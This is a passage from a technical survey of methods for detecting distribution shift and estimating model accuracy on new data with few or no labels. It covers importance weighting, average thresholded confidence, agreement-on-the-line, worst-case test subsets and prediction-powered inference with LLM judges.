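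In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied shifts in real use. They divided English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million user queries, by time, type of user and region, and measured similarity with MAUVE, which approaches 0 as two collections of text become more different. They then trained one model on prompts from the target group or period and another on prompts from elsewhere in WildChat, and used GPT-4o to judge which gave better answers.

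| What differs | MAUVE | Model trained elsewhere loses | Model trained elsewhere wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96, so all three shifts were real. The shift between types of user was the smallest by this measure, but its loss rate was almost as high as the rate for region, so the size of a shift does not reliably predict its effect.

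Comparing the time experiment with the other two is not entirely fair. In the time experiment, the target-period model could train on the same earlier months as the model it was compared with, as well as later ones, whereas in the other two experiments the models' training data came from different users or regions. The two models in the time experiment therefore probably had more in common, which would make their answers closer in quality. A loss means only that the judge preferred the other answer, so an 87% loss rate does not mean that accuracy fell by 87 points.

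Companies can use similar comparisons to check whether their test sets still resemble what users ask. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe such a system at Microsoft, where privacy rules prevent developers from reading users' requests. Inside the protected environment, a language model assigns each request descriptors such as its purpose, subject and expected output. Developers see only the descriptors, 21 in all, including some calculated directly, such as length. For each one, the system measures the distance d between its distribution in real use and in the test set, then calculates

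alignment = 1 − d / (average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares)

with negative values set to zero. A score of 1 means that the shares match exactly, and 0 means that the test set is no closer to real use than a random reshuffling. Experts decide how much weight each descriptor gets in the overall score, and the system reduces the weight of descriptors that largely repeat others.

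Levit and colleagues report an overall alignment of about 0.9 for their synthetic test questions. The score is high partly because the system generates the questions to match the same descriptors it uses to score them. Two sets of requests could match on all 21 descriptors and still differ in difficulty. A language model assigns the descriptors, so an update to that model could look like a change in what users want.

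## Estimating accuracy on new data with few or no labels

Detecting a shift does not show how accurate the model still is. To estimate its accuracy, an evaluator can reuse the labelled source data, study how the model behaves on unlabelled target data, or collect some new labels.

### Reweighting the source data

Importance weighting counts each labelled source example more or less heavily, depending on how common such inputs are in the target data:

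estimated target accuracy = average over source examples of w(x) · c, where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Here c is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. An input that is three times as common in the target data as in the source data counts three times. Apart from sampling error, the result equals the target accuracy if the shift is a covariate shift and every kind of target input also occurs in the source data.

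Even then the estimate can be very imprecise. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the source data and 50% of the target data. Among 1,000 labelled source examples, about 10 belong to this group and get a weight of 50 each, while the other 990 get a weight of about 0.505. Half of the estimate now depends on 10 examples. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (10 · 50² + 990 · 0.505²) ≈ 40

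The 1,000 examples therefore carry about as much information as 40 random examples from the target data. If the model is 80% accurate in both groups, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 target examples.

An evaluator who can choose which source examples to label could take 500 from each group, though finding 500 members of the rare group would mean searching about 50,000 examples. Weighting cannot help with a group that is missing from the source data. For images and text, the weights are also unknown, and they are hard to estimate because each example contains thousands of numbers. One shortcut is to sort examples by the model's confidence and reweight those confidence levels instead.

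### Average thresholded confidence

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that needs no weights. The evaluator first measures the model's accuracy on labelled source examples kept out of training. Each answer also gets a confidence score, such as the highest class probability. The evaluator sets a threshold so that the share of source answers below it equals the model's error rate, which is 10% if its accuracy is 90%. The evaluator then runs the model on the unlabelled target data and counts the answers below the same threshold. If 23% fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 77%.

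The answers below the threshold don't have to be the wrong ones. Some hesitant answers are right and some confident ones are wrong, and the method works as long as these two groups balance:

estimated error − true error = share right but below the threshold − share wrong but above it

ATC sets the threshold so that the two shares are equal on the source data, say at 4% each. If 5% of answers on the target data are right but below the threshold, and 12% are wrong but above it, the true error is 23 − 5 + 12 = 30%, so the estimate of 77% accuracy is seven points too high. ATC therefore overestimates accuracy when a model makes many more confident mistakes on new data, which is the failure that worried Amodei and colleagues in 2016.

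A simpler method takes the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy, but this works only if the model is well calibrated on the target data. ATC depends less on calibration because it uses only how the score ranks the answers, as Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*. Nearly all the common scores rank answers identically when there are two classes, and so give the same estimate, but they can differ when there are three or more. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same highest value, but a score based on entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, ranks the second set as more certain. Maaz and colleagues recommend using the highest probability for text, whereas Garg and colleagues usually got slightly better results with entropy.

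Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. The table shows the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for ATC (with the entropy score) and three other methods. The disagreement method trains two networks on the same data from different random starts and estimates the error rate as the rate at which they disagree.

| Target data | Average confidence | Reweighting by confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
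|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variants of ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

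In the rows marked "new kinds", the classes stay the same but their members change. For example, a "dog" class might contain only breeds absent from training. ATC has the smallest error in every row, but an estimate that is typically off by 11 or 18 points is of little use, and evaluators would most want an estimate in these cases.

### Agreement between models

Estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data is known as unsupervised risk estimation. Some methods do it by comparing several models and assuming something about their mistakes. Take three classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions better than chance, and suppose that whether one is right is independent of whether the others are. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their agreement rate A₁₂ satisfies

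2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. This method needs no labels, but real models often make the same mistakes, which can make these estimates wrong. Three copies of one classifier would agree on every question, and the equations would give each an accuracy of 100% even if it were always wrong.

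Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, replaced the independence assumption with a pattern they had observed. For many shifts, as described earlier, models' accuracies on the old and new data lie on a straight line on the probit scale. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks then lie on nearly the same line. An evaluator can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it for accuracy. With z for a rate on the probit scale, the two steps are

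z(target agreement) = a · z(source agreement) + b

z(target accuracy) ≈ a · z(source accuracy) + b

For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the agreement rates gave a = 0.972 and b = −0.274. A network that scores 80% on ImageNet should therefore score about 70.7% on ImageNetV2. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 68.7%, so in this case the estimate made without labels is two points higher than the one made with them.

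A refined version also uses how often the network being evaluated agrees with each of the others on the target data, so it requires at least three networks. Baek and colleagues tested it with 50 networks on ImageNetV2 and at least 150 on each of the other main shifts. The table compares its average error with ATC's, in percentage points.

| Target data | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Agreement on the line | ATC |
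|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The method's main advantage over ATC is that an evaluator can calculate the fit, shown in the second column, without labels. A poor fit is a warning not to trust the estimate, and ATC has no comparable check. The method still beat ATC on the two shifts with poor fits, though averaging the networks' confidence did slightly better on the wildlife images (4.5 points).

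Someone with only one network can save copies of it during training and compare their predictions. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The method does not suit other kinds of model, such as random forests, because their agreement rates follow a different line from their accuracies.

A good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applied the method to large pretrained models that had been further trained on a specific task. Language models built on different base models followed the pattern on question answering. For image models, the estimates were off by an average of about 2% of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 but 15% on artificially damaged ImageNet images, even after the researchers had excluded shifts where the agreement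 line fit poorly.

### Two clinics with the same inputs

No method can work for every shift, because the same unlabelled data can fit very different accuracies. Suppose a program diagnoses a disease whenever a patient has a cough. At the clinic that tested it, 10% of patients were ill, and 90% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones had a cough. Later, the share of patients with a cough rises from 27% to 55%, and nobody knows why.

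One possible reason is an epidemic that makes half of the patients ill without changing the symptoms, which is label shift. Another is that the clinic has started inviting people with coughs, which is covariate shift because a patient with a cough is as likely to be ill as before.

| Per 1,000 patients | Original data | Epidemic | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a cough | 270 | 550 | 550 |
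| With a cough and ill | 90 | 450 | 183 |
| Without a cough but ill | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| Program's accuracy | 81% | 85% | 63% |

The inputs, the program's answers and its confidence are the same in the last two columns. Any method that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate for both, so that estimate will be wrong by at least 11 points for at least one of them.

Garg and colleagues proved the general result with a similar pair of cases. Unless we restrict the classifier, we can determine its target accuracy only if the source data, the target inputs and our assumptions about the shift together determine p(y | x) for the target. In general, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor for the new data. It can be easier, as Amodei and colleagues had hoped, but only with assumptions about the errors, such as the independence of the three classifiers above.

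The proof does not show that label-free methods usually fail. ATC's record on rebuilt image sets is good evidence that it will do well on another one, but much weaker evidence about how it will do at a clinic where doctors have changed their diagnostic criteria.

### Label-free measures since 2025

Recent methods use more than a model's confidence, which can be misleading. For example, a model might confidently assign nearly every new image to three of its thousand classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 measures in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* and found that the best ones combined confidence with how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes. Across their image tests, the best measure, the nuclear norm of the table of class probabilities, explained 98% of the variation in a model's accuracy across datasets, compared with 89% for ATC. For one modern network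 on damaged ImageNet images, the figures were 97% and 41%.

These percentages describe how closely the nuclear norm follows accuracy, not how far an accuracy estimate is from the true value. To convert the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, an evaluator has to fit a line on other shifted datasets that have labels and assume that the new data follow the same line. The measure also became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others, because a good model's predictions would then be spread unevenly across classes too.

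*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blends the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a model trained on a very broad collection of captioned images, and uses the blend in place of the missing labels. CLIP may recognise an unfamiliar style of image that confuses the classifier. Over 18 sets of results, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the next-best method. Replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised the average error to 7.3, an increase about four times as large as the lead over the next-best method. Progress in reducing typical errors therefore seems slow, at least on image benchmarks.

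### Worst cases within an existing test set

Sometimes there are no target data, for instance when a regulator reviews a model before any hospital has bought it. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat this as a separate and generally harder problem. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) approach it by searching the existing test set for the mix of cases on which the model would do worst.

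The evaluator chooses which variables may change (W), which must keep their distribution (Z), and what share q of the test set to keep. The method then finds

worst-case loss = maximum over h of (1/q) · E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)], with E[h | Z] = q for every value of Z

Here μ is the model's expected loss for given values of W and Z, and h specifies which cases to keep. The condition on h keeps the same share of cases at each value of Z. If Z is age, for example, the method can't increase the expected loss just by selecting old people.

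Suppose W is whether a doctor ordered a blood test, and 10% of patients had the test. A model makes errors on 20% of those patients and on 4% of the rest, so its overall error is 5.6%. The worst half of the data contains all the tested patients and enough untested patients to fill it, and the error there is 7.2%. A fifth of the patients in that half had the test, so 7.2% is also the error to expect at a hospital that orders the test twice as often, if nothing else differs.

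Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a sepsis model, using data from 10,000 emergency patients at a hospital that ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of them. A second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. Keeping the worst 39% of the first hospital's cases produced the same 23% ordering rate, and the model's accuracy on those cases roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging but is only one comparison. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of patients in the first hospital's data had sepsis, so a model that always predicted "no sepsis" would be right about 98% of the time.

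The method can only change how often cases already in the test set occur, so emergency-department records can't be used to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care. Small values of q also leave few cases to average, so the most extreme scenarios need the largest test sets. The result is best read as a list of conditions to check before deployment. It bounds the loss at a new hospital only if that hospital differs in the chosen way and by no more than the chosen amount.

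### What a hundred labels can do

Labeling a random sample of the target data avoids all these assumptions. If the model gets 80% of the sample right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 71% to 87% with 100 labels and 76% to 84% with 400, so quadrupling the labels halves the interval's width. These intervals hold under any type of shift, including concept shift, as long as the sample is random and the labels are correct.

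The next table compares the label-free methods with random sampling by showing how many randomly sampled labels would give the same average error if the true accuracy were 80%.

| Estimate | Average error (points) | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| ATC, natural variants of ImageNet | 0.8 | about 1,600 |
| Agreement on the line, ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | about 240 |
| ATC, rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | about 125 |
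| Agreement on the line, tumour images | 5.5 | about 35 |
| Li and colleagues' method, all datasets | 6.5 | about 25 |
| ATC, living things of new kinds | 11.4 | about 8 |

A label-free estimate can be more accurate than one based on a thousand labels when the type of shift is familiar, but less accurate than one based on ten labels when it is unfamiliar. An evaluator without labels often can't tell whether the shift is familiar. A few dozen labels would be a better basis for a decision than most of the methods in the lower half of the table, and the resulting estimate would have a known margin of error.

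An evaluator can also use a few labels to check a label-free estimate informally. If ATC predicts 77% accuracy and only 60 of 100 randomly chosen answers are right, the interval of 50% to 69% rules out the prediction. The evaluator then knows not to rely on ATC for later data of the same kind.

Small samples are much less informative about rare cases. If 4% of hospital patients have sepsis, a random sample of 400 would include about 16 with the disease. A sensitivity of 60% measured on 16 patients has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. A hospital would do better to collect extra sepsis cases and measure sensitivity on those separately.

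### Adding a model's judgements to a few labels

Labeling a language model's answers is expensive because someone has to read each one, so evaluators often use another model as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain why such a judge can give misleading scores even when it is usually right. A judge that marks 90% of answers correctly can overestimate or underestimate a model's accuracy by up to ten percentage points, and this bias can differ between models. Without further assumptions, the judge's scores reliably rank two models only if they are more than 20 points apart.

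A judge that is weaker than every model it marks can even reverse their ranking. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and each model correctly answers all the questions the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

Prediction-powered inference uses a few true labels to remove this bias:

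estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (true mark − judge's mark) on the labelled ones

Suppose a judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 85%. On 400 other answers that people have also marked, the judge accepts 84% but only 78% are right. Subtracting this 6-point difference from 85% gives an estimated accuracy of 79%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as both sets of answers are random samples from the same target distribution.

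The gain in precision depends on the judge. If 8% of all answers are wrong ones that the judge accepts and 2% are right ones that it rejects, the margin of error in this example is 3.1 points, compared with 4.1 for the 400 labels alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures such gains by the effective sample size, the number of labels that would give an interval of the same width without a judge (about 675 here). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's marks by a factor λ. With the right λ, even a poor judge never makes the estimate less precise than the labels alone would, and in this example the effective sample size rises to about 740.

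Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge marks. This proof is for right-or-wrong marks, and a slightly weaker limit applies to graded ones. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. A judge therefore saves the least work on the newest models, which developers most want to assess.

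An evaluator might instead measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct all later scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these rates in the estimate and allows them to vary between kinds of answer. This variation matters under dataset shift because a judge whose error rates were measured on short factual answers may make quite different mistakes on long medical ones. An evaluator who collects new labels from the target data does not have to assume that the rates carry over.

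*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* warns that the usual formula for these intervals becomes unreliable with very few labels, and that the intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who keeps adding labels until the result looks good needs a method designed for repeated checking, like the monitors in the previous section. Most prediction-powered methods also assume that earlier results did not influence which items people label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). That paper extends the approach to rankings built from labels chosen in light of earlier results.

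### How far the 2016 request has been met

ATC partly provides the single method for speech, text and images that Amodei and colleagues wanted. The same procedure estimated accuracy to within two points on Amazon reviews and within one on natural variants of ImageNet. But its estimates were 18 points off on new kinds of objects, so it isn't consistent even within vision, and Garg and colleagues did not test it on speech. Agreement on the line is closer in spirit to what Amodei and colleagues wanted because it includes a way to detect when it will fail, though this check is not fully reliable.

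Accuracy is harder to estimate when a language model gives written answers, because ATC and the nuclear norm need a probability for each class in a fixed list. The older ideas still help when the answers are simple predictions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that the spread of a language model's predictions on unlabelled data is a strong indicator of how well it will do on a task.

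Language models can also predict another model's mistakes. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used them to predict where four text classifiers would go wrong in 15 domains, then ranked the domains by predicted accuracy. These rankings were better than those based on how much the text had changed. The rankings were most reliable when the true accuracies were far apart and the predicted mistakes matched the real ones. An evaluator needs labels to check the second condition, so the method is more useful for deciding where to collect labels than for replacing them.

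The request for a bound has a better answer, if only because the 2016 setting allowed for a few labels from the new distribution. A random sample of 100 labelled examples gives a bound that is valid for any shift and any type of model, and a good judge can tighten it. This method is old statistics, and it works only once the new data exist and someone can label them. When a system receives unfamiliar inputs that no one has labelled yet, every estimate of its accuracy still depends on assumptions about the shift or the model's errors. The two-clinic example shows why better methods alone won't remove the need for those assumptions.
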